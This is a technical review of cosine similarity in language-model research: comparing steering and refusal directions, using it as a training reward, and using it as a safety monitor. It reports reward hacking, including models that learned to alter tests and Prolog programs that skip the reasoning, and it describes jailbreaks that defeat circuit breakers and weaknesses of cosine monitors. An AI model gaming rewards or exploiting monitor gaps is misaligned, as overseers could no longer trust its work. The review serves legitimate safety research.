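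The directions are clearly different, but a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence about whether they share a mechanism. Ten of the 11 sets drew their harmless prompts from the same pool. If the mean hidden states for two categories and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless mean then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Any two unrelated kinds of prompt could produce this result. The one set with its own harmless prompts had an average cosine of 0.38 with the others, compared with 0.59 among the other ten. This is consistent with the shared pool raising the cosines, although that set also differed in content.

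Joad and colleagues then added each direction to Gemma's hidden states. At the highest strength, all 11 directions made the model refuse at least 88% of harmful prompts and 88% of harmless ones. Near-identical results across directions are unsurprising when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, the model refused between 47% and 100% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

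Most of that variation seems to come from how strongly each direction acts at a given length. At one of two intermediate strengths, six of the directions made Gemma refuse 65% to 71% of harmless prompts and 95% to 100% of harmful ones, so the trade-off between the two rates was similar once the strengths were adjusted. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B, which hardly changed either rate.

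The directions also produced different kinds of refusal, which a count of refusals alone would not show. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's nature or abilities. Every refusal cited safety or ethics when they used the direction for inappropriate topics, and 76% cited an unclear request when they used the direction for incomplete questions. The contrast was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where most directions led mainly to refusals on safety grounds.

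The results differed further when Joad and colleagues removed a direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along it. In Gemma, removing a direction from a single category eliminated at most about 14% of refusals. In Qwen, it eliminated from about 1% to over 70%, depending on the direction.

A simple model explains how directions can look interchangeable when added but different when removed. Suppose refusal depends on the hidden state's component along a direction g, and that this component is a. Let r be another direction, which has a cosine of c with g, and let both have length 1. If the hidden state has no other component along r, then

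- adding αr raises the component along g by αc
- removing r leaves a component of a(1 − c²) along g

With c = 0.5, adding r at twice the strength is as effective as adding g, but removing r still leaves 75% of the refusal signal. So adding a direction at high strength is a poor test of whether it is the one the model normally uses.

Sampling noise complicates the removal results. Joad and colleagues also built directions from mixtures of all 11 sets. Five such directions, built in the same way from different random prompts, eliminated between 17% and 64% of Qwen's refusals. A difference between two categories could therefore partly reflect which 32 prompts were used for each. Joad and colleagues take the success of mixed directions as evidence of a shared refusal component, and they report in their summary that these directions eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals. But those figures match other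 recipes in their detailed results, where the mixtures eliminated only 35% to 46% on average in the three models. The lower figures still support a shared component, but less strongly.

### Over 800 perpendicular vectors for writing code

An informal experiment from 2024 found a more extreme mismatch between angle and effect in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates. It started with a vector that made the model answer every question in Python code when added at layer 8. The experiment then used gradient descent to search for new vectors that produced the same average hidden state at layer 16 as the original did on one prompt. Each new vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the cosine similarity between any two was zero. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, and they also worked on other prompts.

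One reply suggested that every vector has a small component along a single "write code" direction. This explanation works only if a component about a tenth as long as the original vector is enough to make the model write code. The squared cosines of perpendicular vectors with any one direction add up to at most 1, so the typical cosine for 800 vectors is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, so their typical component along the shared direction is at most about 0.7, compared with the original vector's length of 7.

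Averaging the vectors tests whether their effect comes from a shared direction, because the average keeps their mean component along that direction while the rest partly cancels. If the effect depended only on that component, the average should still make the model write code. Instead, with the average of the first 20 vectors, the model gave an ordinary refusal when asked for instructions to build a bomb.

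In another reply, a commenter pointed out that averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length makes the result √20 times shorter, so its length falls from about 20 to 4.5. The individual vectors had also stopped working when shortened to a length of 7. When the experimenter scaled the averages back up, they produced code again, so they had failed because they were too short, not because the vectors were incompatible. But the short average had kept the shared component, so its failure is still hard to explain with a simple linear account.

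A later reply compared the model's hidden states at layer 16 and found that different code vectors led to nearly parallel states, while random vectors did not. The layers in between had apparently turned perpendicular inputs into almost the same output. The search partly guaranteed this result, because it selected vectors that led to matching states at that layer. The experiment therefore shows that perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, but not that steering vectors built from ordinary prompts often do. The new vectors' greater length is another reason to suspect that they are unusual.

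### Can behaviour identify a unique direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on a model can never identify a unique direction. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in the hidden state change the token scores. Steering with v changes the scores by about αJv. If n is a vector that J maps to zero, then

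J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect, to a first approximation. If n is perpendicular to v and three times as long, their cosine is only 1/√10, or 0.32, and a longer n brings it closer to zero. (Unlike the rescalings of the softmax layer, this leaves the model's weights unchanged.)

The argument is valid wherever such an n exists, but J varies between prompts, and the same n has to work for all of them. J also has many more rows than columns, so there may be no direction that it maps exactly to zero. A direction with very little effect would be enough in practice, but we would have to measure how many of these exist.

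Venkatesh and Kurapath try to answer this question by collecting hidden states from 200 prompts and counting the directions in which those states vary. They find about 60 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, and treat the rest as having no effect on the output. But 200 hidden states can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the directions would show no variation in any model of this width. Deliberately changing hidden states along a direction in which they rarely vary may also have a large effect on the output.

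The paper's main experiment adds a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each steering vector. It tests five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and uses classifiers to score the outputs. The paper compares the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treats values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Chance alone would give about 0.11 for two identical vectors with 100 independent outputs each, so the added vector made little or no detectable difference.

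If steering still works after a perpendicular vector is added to the steering vector, that is weak evidence about low cosines, because the addition may hardly change the direction. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector of length 10 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and its cosine with the original is still 0.995. In that case, the result would show only that steering tolerates small errors in direction.

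In their appendix, they test a larger change. They add a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector itself, so the combined vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. In Qwen, this addition moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as the original steering vector had moved them from the unsteered model's scores, depending on the trait. In Llama, the range was 54% to 84%. The original and combined vectors did not have equivalent effects on the scores.

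Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which the perpendicular addition moved the scores only 47% to 73% as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Geometry predicts much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the hidden state by L, while replacing a vector of length L with a perpendicular one of the same length moves it by √2 L. If the scores responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios in Qwen, from 0.67 to 0.73, were close to this. Those in Llama were lower, so another factor may also affect the scores there.

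Venkatesh and Kurapath compared two ways to build a steering vector. One takes the average difference between contrasting prompts, and the other takes the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d never exceeded 0.26. They conclude that even vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can be equivalent.

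The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, however, so the same calculation could have returned the reversed vector and a cosine of 0.54 instead of −0.54. The reported results also don't compare the classifier scores under each vector with those of the unsteered model. If neither vector changed a trait much, the steered outputs would score about the same whatever the angle between the vectors. This is a plausible explanation for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, since two vectors with strong, roughly linear effects would be unlikely to push sentiment the same way while pointing in such different directions.

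In another test with different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but d divides by the spread of the scores, so noisier scores should not systematically increase it. The mathematical argument is a good reason not to infer from a low cosine that two directions have different effects, but the experiments are much weaker evidence that steering vectors with low cosines usually have the same effect.

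### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Even directions with a cosine of exactly 0 may not be independent. Removing one leaves a hidden state's component along the other unchanged at that layer, but the later layers are nonlinear and can mix the two. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) report a strong interaction between a persona direction and a refusal direction whose cosine was only −0.18 or −0.28, depending on the model.

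Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions p and q meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the hidden state and the other unchanged in every layer examined:

cos(h, p) = cos(h without q, p) and cos(h, q) = cos(h without p, q)

Here "h without q" is the hidden state the model produces when q is removed from each of those layers. This tests for interactions that the angle between p and q can't reveal.

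Using cosine in the definition causes a small problem, because removing one direction shortens the hidden state and so can change its cosine with the other. For example, if h = (3, 4), with p along the second axis and q along the first, the cosine between h and p is 0.8. Removing q turns h into (0, 4), whose cosine with p is 1, although its component along p is still 4. The two directions fail the test even though neither affects the other. In a real model, a single direction usually makes up a small part of the hidden state, so the error is smaller. If it accounts for a tenth of the length, removing it raises the cosine with the other direction by only 0.5%. Measuring projections instead would avoid the problem.

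Two directions can have a low cosine, and even be representationally independent, yet have the same visible effect on behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues found several nearly independent directions that all influenced refusal. They interpret these as separate mechanisms for the same behaviour.

### What does a sound comparison need?

Many papers judge whether a cosine is low by comparing it with 1/√d, the textbook standard deviation for random directions in d dimensions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this to count any cosine beyond 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) sets its cut-off at two standard deviations, or about 0.03, but also finds that random text tokens in the middle layers of one of its models have an average cosine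 of 0.75. Subtracting one activation from another removes the offset they share, but may leave more variance in some directions than in others, which would make this cut-off too low.

Luo and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing their sycophancy vector with three kinds of random direction, 320 of each.

| Random directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share above 0.5 |
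|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all dimensions | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the eight directions of greatest variance | 0.34 | 8% |
| Averages of the real differences with random signs | 0.58 | 25% |

A cosine of 0.3 is about 21 standard deviations from zero under the first baseline and less than one under the second. If the steering vector lay entirely within the eight high-variance directions, the second baseline would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or 0.35. The measured standard deviation is almost as high, so nearly all of the vector must lie within those eight directions. Two unrelated steering vectors confined to such a small space could easily have a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3.

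The third baseline is less suitable for deciding whether two behaviours are related, because its directions reuse the differences that made the original vector. Randomly flipping the signs of these differences makes the cosine with the original vector average zero across draws, but any single draw may still have a large positive or negative cosine. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily fix this, because the new average's component along the original vector and its total length both shrink as 1/√n, so their ratio, which gives the cosine, stays about the same size.

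A better general baseline draws random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, so that they concentrate in the same directions to the same degree. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) explains that, for word vectors, this baseline keeps the mean and covariance of the data but loses clusters and extreme values, because each coordinate follows a bell curve. The baseline also needs plenty of data. With too few examples, a common remedy called shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance towards an even spread, which makes the random vectors too evenly distributed. This could make ordinary cosines between steering vectors look remarkable, and the risk is considerable with a few hundred pairs and thousands of dimensions.

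The baseline directions should also be built the same way as the directions being compared. For Joad and colleagues' refusal directions, one could replace the refused prompts with unrelated groups of ordinary prompts and still subtract the mean of the same harmless pool. If the resulting directions also had cosines near 0.5 with each other, the shared pool would explain the typical value even if the kinds of refusal were unrelated.

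Rebuilding a direction from different data shows how high its cosine with another direction could have been. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) builds emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers, then compares directions built from separate halves of the group. The "angry" direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself across the two halves and 0.60 with "surprised". For "happy", the figures were 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprised". A different emotion was almost as similar as the same emotion from different speakers. Without the comparison across halves, 0.60 might look like evidence of two related but distinct emotions. The cosine of "sad" with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion, and steering worked for "sad" but not for the emotions with small margins.

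A rough correction for this noise is possible. Suppose each estimated direction is the true one plus independent noise, and that two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of r. If r is the same for both behaviours, then

observed cosine ≈ r × true cosine

With r = 0.65 and an observed cosine of 0.60, the true cosine would be about 0.92. The same correction barely changes the refusal results, because r was at least about 0.96 there. The two halves need separate prompts and speakers, since shared noise would raise r and make the correction too small.

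A claim about mechanisms also needs interventions, because resampling and a good baseline can't show what a direction does. The researcher should steer with each vector, measure both behaviours, and compare the results with the unsteered model and with random directions. Evenly spread random directions are too weak a comparison. In Luo and colleagues' test, the sycophancy vector had an effect of 4.2 on their scale, compared with a 95th percentile of 2.3 for evenly spread random directions and 3.8 for random directions confined to the high-variance space.

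The interventions should cover several strengths, including some well below the point where every vector produces the same extreme behaviour. They should remove directions as well as add them, because a direction that can trigger a behaviour may not be the one the model normally uses to produce it. Repeating the interventions with resampled directions shows how much the results vary by chance, and reading the outputs can reveal differences that a single rate doesn't capture.

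## Can cosine similarity serve as a reward or training objective?

Cosine similarity can be used to reward a model for the content of its answers if there is a good reference to compare them with and other rewards cover what the encoder misses, such as correctness or the right language. Using it alone is risky because training pushes the model toward whatever the encoder overrates. Some methods instead put the cosine between hidden states directly into the training loss, but training can then lower the loss without removing the content the developer wants to remove.

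### From a similarity score to a training signal

A program can check the answer to a sum but not the quality of an explanation, and asking a large language model to judge every attempt is slow and costly. A cheaper design compares each answer with a reference from a person or a stronger model, using an encoder f that training leaves unchanged:

reward = cos( f(answer), f(reference) )

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many recent studies use GRPO or a close relative, which rates each answer against a group of others to the same prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, give a typical formula:

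advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.000001)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose three answers have cosines of 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.00082, gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Cosines of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same advantages, so a common offset that squeezes all the scores into a narrow range doesn't weaken the training signal.

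But the same step also magnifies the encoder's noise. If a harmless change of wording moves a cosine by 0.003, it can move an answer from worst to best in this group, and training will respond as strongly as it would to a real improvement. Random errors like this slow learning but partly cancel out over many prompts, whereas a consistent bias, such as one towards longer answers, doesn't.

It also matters whether the developer combines the rewards before or after normalising them. Suppose the answer with a cosine of 0.991 is correct and earns an extra reward of 1, while the other two are wrong and earn 0. Adding the rewards before normalising gives advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so the correct answer ranks first. Wang and colleagues normalise each reward separately and then add them. With equal weights, that would give 0.19, −0.71 and 0.52, and a wrong answer would rank first because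 its cosine is 0.002 higher. Adding first is safer here, but when all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, tiny differences in cosine still determine the advantages.

### Why training is a harder test than measurement

Cosine similarity can agree well with human ratings on ordinary texts and still be a poor reward. Training favours the answers with the highest scores, and those scores are partly due to the encoder's errors. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Score and quality then have a correlation of 0.71, which would be respectable for an encoder. But the best-scoring of 1,000 answers will typically score about 4.6 above the average, and on average half of that excess comes from error.

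Training can do worse than this, because each update moves the model further towards answers unlike any the encoder has been tested on. The errors also depend on content, since reversing a claim often barely lowers its cosine similarity with the original. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that exploiting an incomplete reward is the rational result of optimising it. In its programming example, models rewarded only for passing tests learned to alter the tests, and attempts at cheating approached 80%. Developers usually penalise drifting too far from the starting model, which limits the search but also what the model can learn.

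### Do the answers get better?

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) report the comparison most favourable to a cosine reward in *Shaping Explanations*. They trained a model to explain answers to the Italian medical-school entrance exam. Every version of the reward gave points for correctness and format, and scored the explanation by one of three methods: the cosine between text embeddings, ROUGE (which counts shared wording) or a language model judge. Three other language models then compared the explanations in pairs. The model trained with the cosine reward scored 47 rating points higher than the ROUGE version, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Accuracy on reasoning questions was almost the same for all three, at 58.1%, 58.0% and 58.0%. The cosine reward seems to have improved the explanations without making the model better at finding answers.

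Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, tested whether a similarity reward could teach Qwen3-4B to handle Tibetan without damaging its Chinese. They trained the model to imitate 5,000 of the examples, then used reinforcement learning on the rest. The reward was the cosine similarity between the model's output and a reference text, set to zero below a threshold, plus a point for writing in the right language. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate all the examples. The table shows how similar each model's outputs were to the references, how often a language model preferred those outputs, and the model's average score on a Chinese reading test.

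| | Imitation | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: similarity | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Translation: preferred by judge | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Translation: Chinese reading | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Headlines: similarity | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Headlines: preferred by judge | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Headlines: Chinese reading | 44.2 | 45.1 |

The model rewarded for similarity to the references ended up less similar to them than the model trained to imitate them. The rewarded model's advantage in headlines makes sense, since an article can have many good headlines and imitation rewards only one. Zhang and colleagues also credit the semantic reward with preserving the model's Chinese, but the imitation run used a learning rate 40 times higher and three passes through the data instead of one. The rewarded model's smaller updates may explain much of the difference. One could test this by measuring how well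 a model keeps its Chinese when trained by reinforcement learning with a different reward, or by imitation with similarly small updates.

A similarity reward is most useful when correct answers are too rare to learn from. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, Plashchinsky (2025) trained the small 2019 model GPT-2 on five short tasks, using reference answers from a much stronger "parent" model. When the reward was 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise, GPT-2 received almost no reward in 100,000 attempts and hardly improved. A cosine reward gave partial credit for near misses, and the average reward rose on every task.

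This shows that the model learned to raise the reward, but the average reward is not a measure of accuracy. An average of 0.7 on the antonym task could mean that 70% of the answers were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that every answer was a related but wrong word. On the task of copying a text exactly, the reward levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8, although a perfect copy would score 1.

### When similarity and correctness come apart

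Mathematics allows a cleaner test because a program can check the answers. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve school maths problems by writing programs in Prolog, a logic programming language. One reward covered correctness, syntax and format. Another added similarity to a reference program, which was the average of the cosine between the two programs' text embeddings and the share of the reference's predicate names that the model also used. The table compares these two rewards on 375 problems, with one attempt each, for four styles of prompt. Similarity is on a scale from 0 to 100.

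| Prompt asks for | Accuracy without similarity reward | Accuracy with it | Similarity without it | Similarity with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minimal template | 77.9% | 80.3% | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| Numbered steps | 85.3% | 73.6% | 5.6 | 29.1 |
| A name for every quantity | 34.4% | 33.1% | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| A check of its own reasoning | 74.4% | 79.7% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Similarity rose with all four prompts, but accuracy rose with only two. Average accuracy across the prompts fell slightly, from 68.0% to 66.7%. When the model could make up to 20 attempts, the average was 82.7% with both rewards. Each figure comes from one training run, and with 375 problems a change of two or three points could easily be chance, so only the fall of almost 12 points with the numbered-steps prompt stands out.

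In the same runs, the similarity reward did little to encourage the programs Mellgren and colleagues wanted, which do the reasoning in Prolog so that people can audit it. Without the similarity reward, the model mostly reasoned in ordinary language and wrote a program that just stated the result. They call this reward hacking, because a correct answer earned full marks whether or not the program did the reasoning. With the numbered-steps prompt, the similarity reward raised similarity about fivefold, but the share of programs with real logical structure rose only from 1.1% to 3.2%. A third version of the reward, which scored structure directly and made several other changes, raised that share to 66.9%, although accuracy fell to 64.3%. A developer who can specify the wanted property is probably better off rewarding it directly than relying on similarity to a good example.

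### Raw hidden states as a reward

Cosine rewards usually compare text embeddings, but Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, used raw hidden states from a model's final layer. The model starts partway through a long text and generates a few tokens. Its reward is the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of these tokens and those of the real continuation. The researchers trained two models designed for long texts and tested them on 12 tasks.

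The cosine reward gave average scores of 16.9 and 17.0, compared with 16.6 and 16.5 for a reward that counted exact matches. Ordinary next-token training scored 13.5 and 15.7, so most of the gain came from training on whole sequences rather than from the choice of reward. A reward based on Euclidean distance did about as well as cosine. Results worsened when the model generated passages of seven tokens instead of five, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to the reward becoming less sharp.

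The reward is computed from the hidden states of the model being trained, but two parts of the training method work against raising the reward by making all those states alike. The update treats the reward as a fixed number and changes only the token probabilities, and group normalisation cancels any increase that all the answers share.

*SAEPO* (2026) uses similarity only to decide which tokens in a solution deserve credit for the result, while a separate reward scores the solution itself. Cosine gave the highest average accuracy of the four measures the paper tested, ahead of Euclidean distance and the plain dot product.

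### Rewards from pictures, and the use of a baseline

Before these text rewards, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) trained a simulated humanoid with a reward that compared images to text. The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the rendered scene and of a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The humanoid learned five of the eight poses tested, and larger CLIP models gave better rewards.

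They improved the reward with a second, neutral description, such as "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the scene, the goal and this baseline, all of length 1. The method projects s onto the line through b and g, which removes everything that doesn't help to tell the goal from the baseline, such as the background. At full strength, the reward is

1 − ½ ‖(projection of s) − g‖²

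A setting between 0 and 1 mixes the projected and original embeddings, and at 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine.

Later work treats image-text similarity as one option among several. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), lists it alongside asking a language model for feedback, having one write the reward as code, and using one to choose the actions. Wang and colleagues reward descriptions of film clips for their CLIP cosine similarity to individual frames, and combine this with three other rewards. One version of their similarity reward uses the frame that best matches the whole description, while the other scores each sentence separately. The first did slightly better in their tests (73.1 compared with 72.4 on a 100-point scale, from single training runs), although it sounds easier to game, since one vivid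 detail might be enough to earn a high score.

Pappone and colleagues use a simpler correction for text, because explanations generally had high cosines with one another:

reward = cos(answer, reference) − cos(answer, average text)

They multiply the result by 4 to spread it over the range from 0 to 1. The baseline differs from answer to answer, so subtracting it still has an effect under group normalisation, which would cancel a constant. More is subtracted from generic answers, which is useful if a model might otherwise settle on a template.

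However, if all the embeddings have length 1, the corrected reward equals the dot product of the answer with (reference − average), so it can keep rising as the answer moves past the reference and away from the average. Suppose the reference and the average have a cosine of 0.75, which would fit the factor of 4. An exact copy of the reference then scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while an answer with a cosine of 0.97 with the reference and 0.56 with the average scores 0.41. Rocamonde and colleagues' projected reward uses the same direction but peaks at the goal's position along it, so it doesn't favour overshooting. It is unknown whether real texts can overshoot this far, but a developer could check by looking for answers that score higher than the references themselves.

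*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a model that summarises a group's opinions. The reward is meant to keep the summary in line with the majority when some participants try to hijack it by inserting instructions to the model. It compares each summary with one written without an attack, then subtracts the summary's cosine similarity to the average of 3,000 random summaries. The factor is 2 instead of 4, presumably because the encoder's scores are more spread out.

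With two other defences already in place, an attack changed the summary's position in 41.6% of cases before this training and 20.2% afterwards. The similarity reward may account for little of this drop, because the model also earned a full point whenever its summary matched the majority, and it had instructions to count the opinions first. A summary with the opposite conclusion would probably still have a high cosine with the reference, so the point for matching the majority, not the similarity reward, addresses the main danger.

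### Documented cases of gaming

The best-described failures come from similarity rewards in general, not all of which use embeddings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded their similarity to human ones, judged by another language model. When the reward measured only how many of the human points appeared, the model produced far too many critiques. When the reward also penalised surplus points, the model eventually learned to repeat the same critique, and its responses grew very long while its final judgements got worse. The remedy was to tell the language model scoring similarity to look for repetition first.

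*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) guards against a similar problem in long tasks, where a failed attempt can contain many steps that resemble a successful one without making progress. It gives a step credit only if the step matches a later point in the successful attempt than any previous step did, so an agent that walks through the same door ten times gets credit once. The method scores similarity by feeding both texts to one model together instead of using a cosine.

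The Tibetan study is the clearest reported case of a problem with embedding rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese when the reward did not include a point for using the right language. The encoder had been trained on pairs of translations to give both languages similar embeddings, so the similarity score did little to penalise a mixture. Correcting for a common offset would not have added the missing information about language.

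Even this case doesn't clearly show a model fooling the encoder. In the one run without the language check, similarity to the references fell to 0.231, compared with 0.716 in the main run. A model that had fooled the encoder should have kept a high similarity. That run also rewarded BLEU, a measure of shared wording, so we can't tell which part of the reward caused the collapse.

Plashchinsky's sentiment task may be another case. The model had to turn a positive sentence into a negative one, and its reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while its outputs lost nearly all their variety. We would expect this if the model had found a few stock complaints that suit most prompts, and Plashchinsky warns that templated answers can score well. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether this happened.

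### Pushing hidden states apart

Circuit breakers use cosine similarity in the opposite way, by training a model to lower it. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They take a frozen copy of the model and compare its hidden states with those of the copy in training, on two sets of texts:

loss = c₁ max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + c₂ ‖k_old − k_new‖

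Here h is a hidden state for harmful content and k is one for ordinary content. The first term pushes the new states for harmful content away from their original direction until the two are perpendicular. The maximum with 0 then stops the push, so the term doesn't drive the states towards the opposite direction. The second term preserves both the length and direction of the states for ordinary content. As training proceeds, the weights c₁ and c₂ shift emphasis from the first term to the second. If the method works, the model's output becomes incoherent once it starts producing harmful content, however the request was phrased.

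Unlike the reward methods, this loss acts on the hidden states, so the common offset affects it. Take a state with a component of 3 along the offset and 1 along its individual part, written (3, 1). Reversing the individual part, to (3, −1), lowers the cosine with the original state only to 0.8. But changing only the offset component, to (−1/3, 1), lowers it to exactly 0. The loss can therefore reach its minimum while the hidden state still contains everything specific to the harmful text. Such an abnormal state may well disrupt the later layers, which is the method's purpose, but a cosine of 0 doesn't show that the model has lost the information. Training a classifier to recover the information could test for that.

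Zou and colleagues reported that far fewer attacks succeeded, with little loss of general ability. Later evaluations found the protection real but weaker than it first appeared. Schwinn and Geisler showed in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a better-tuned attack on the model's input vectors defeated it completely, though this attack requires access to the model's internals. Li, Han and colleagues found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people who spread their attempts over several turns succeeded much more often than automated single-message attacks. The loss lowers the cosine on the harmful texts in its training set, but an attacker can look for ways to elicit the same content that those texts don't cover.

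## Can cosine similarity serve as a monitor?

Cosine similarity can serve as a low-compute first filter, but it is a weak monitor on its own. A monitor needs to rank inputs and set a threshold for flagging them, and in published tests both the rankings and the thresholds often became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of input. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on hidden states, usually do better, but they share some of the same weaknesses, including false alarms on harmless text about dangerous subjects.

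### Comparing messages with stored examples

The simplest design compares text embeddings with stored examples, so it works without access to the model's internals. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes a monitor of this kind for coding agents that forget instructions or repeat mistakes during long sessions. It stores sentences about good habits and about mistakes the user has complained of, then scores each user message:

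score = average cosine with the 3 closest good examples − average cosine with the 3 closest bad ones

A score below −0.032 raises an alarm, as does a cosine of at least 0.538 with any single bad example.

The phrasing of the stored examples affected the monitor's performance more than anything else Wang tried. Wang measured this by AUROC, the probability that the monitor ranks a random good case and a random bad case in the right order (0.5 is chance). When the stored examples were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", AUROC was 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of concrete actions, which look more like users' messages, raised it to 0.79, and further changes raised it to 0.92. These figures come from 100 invented prompts. On messages from real sessions, which a language model had labelled, AUROC was 0.83.

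Automatic status messages also set off false alarms because they shared technical vocabulary with the stored mistakes. A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on the user's message, so it can be used to flag a request that resembles past trouble but not to detect that the agent has started to misbehave.

### Cosine against projection

The other design compares a hidden state h with a stored direction v for refusal, harm or a character trait. The developer can use either cosine or projection, which differ by the length of the hidden state:

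cos(h, v) = (projection of h onto v) / ‖h‖

The same cosine threshold can require very different projections onto the monitored direction, because hidden states vary in length between tokens and layers. A projection of 5 gives a cosine of 0.1 when the hidden state has length 50, but only 0.025 when it has length 200. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm only in the first case. Reaching that threshold takes a projection of 2.5 at length 50 and 10 at length 200.

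Unlike cosine, projection depends on the length of the hidden state. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, so a projection of 5 might be remarkable in one layer and ordinary in another. Each block also normalises its input, which is an argument for cosine, since cosine ignores length too. The safest approach with either measure is to fix the layer and token position, then set the threshold from scores on ordinary text.

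When the layer and position are fixed, the choice may matter little. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this with Latent Guard, a monitor from 2025 that uses the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts:

score = average over layers of [ cos(h, harmful mean) − cos(h, harmless mean) ]

The subtraction removes most of the offset that the two means share. Mishra and colleagues compared this score with a projection onto the difference between the two means at a single layer, taking both at the last token before the model's reply. Across 15 models, Latent Guard caught 0.3 percentage points more harmful prompts than the projection at the same false-alarm rate, and its AUROC was 0.001 lower. These results give no sign that either measure is better, though the two monitors also used different numbers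 of layers.

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), the cosine similarity between hidden states and the mean hidden state of 50 benign prompts moved in the wrong direction in both models tested, though projection onto a subspace moved as expected in one of them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vector length, because a subspace contains more directions than a single mean. The mean also includes the offset common to all hidden states, so the cosine may have mostly measured that offset.

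### HiddenDetect on new kinds of input

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a cosine monitor for models that take both images and text. At each layer, they apply the unembedding to the final token's hidden state to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then take the cosine between these scores and a vector with a 1 for each refusal-related token, such as "sorry" or "illegal", and a 0 for every other token. The final score combines the cosines from a range of layers, which they chose using six safe and six unsafe prompts.

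This cosine can change even when the token probabilities don't. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with scores of (2, 0, 0), and only the first is a refusal token. The cosine is 1, but adding 2 to every score lowers it to 4/√24, or about 0.82, without changing the probabilities. Subtracting the average score before computing the cosine would fix this.

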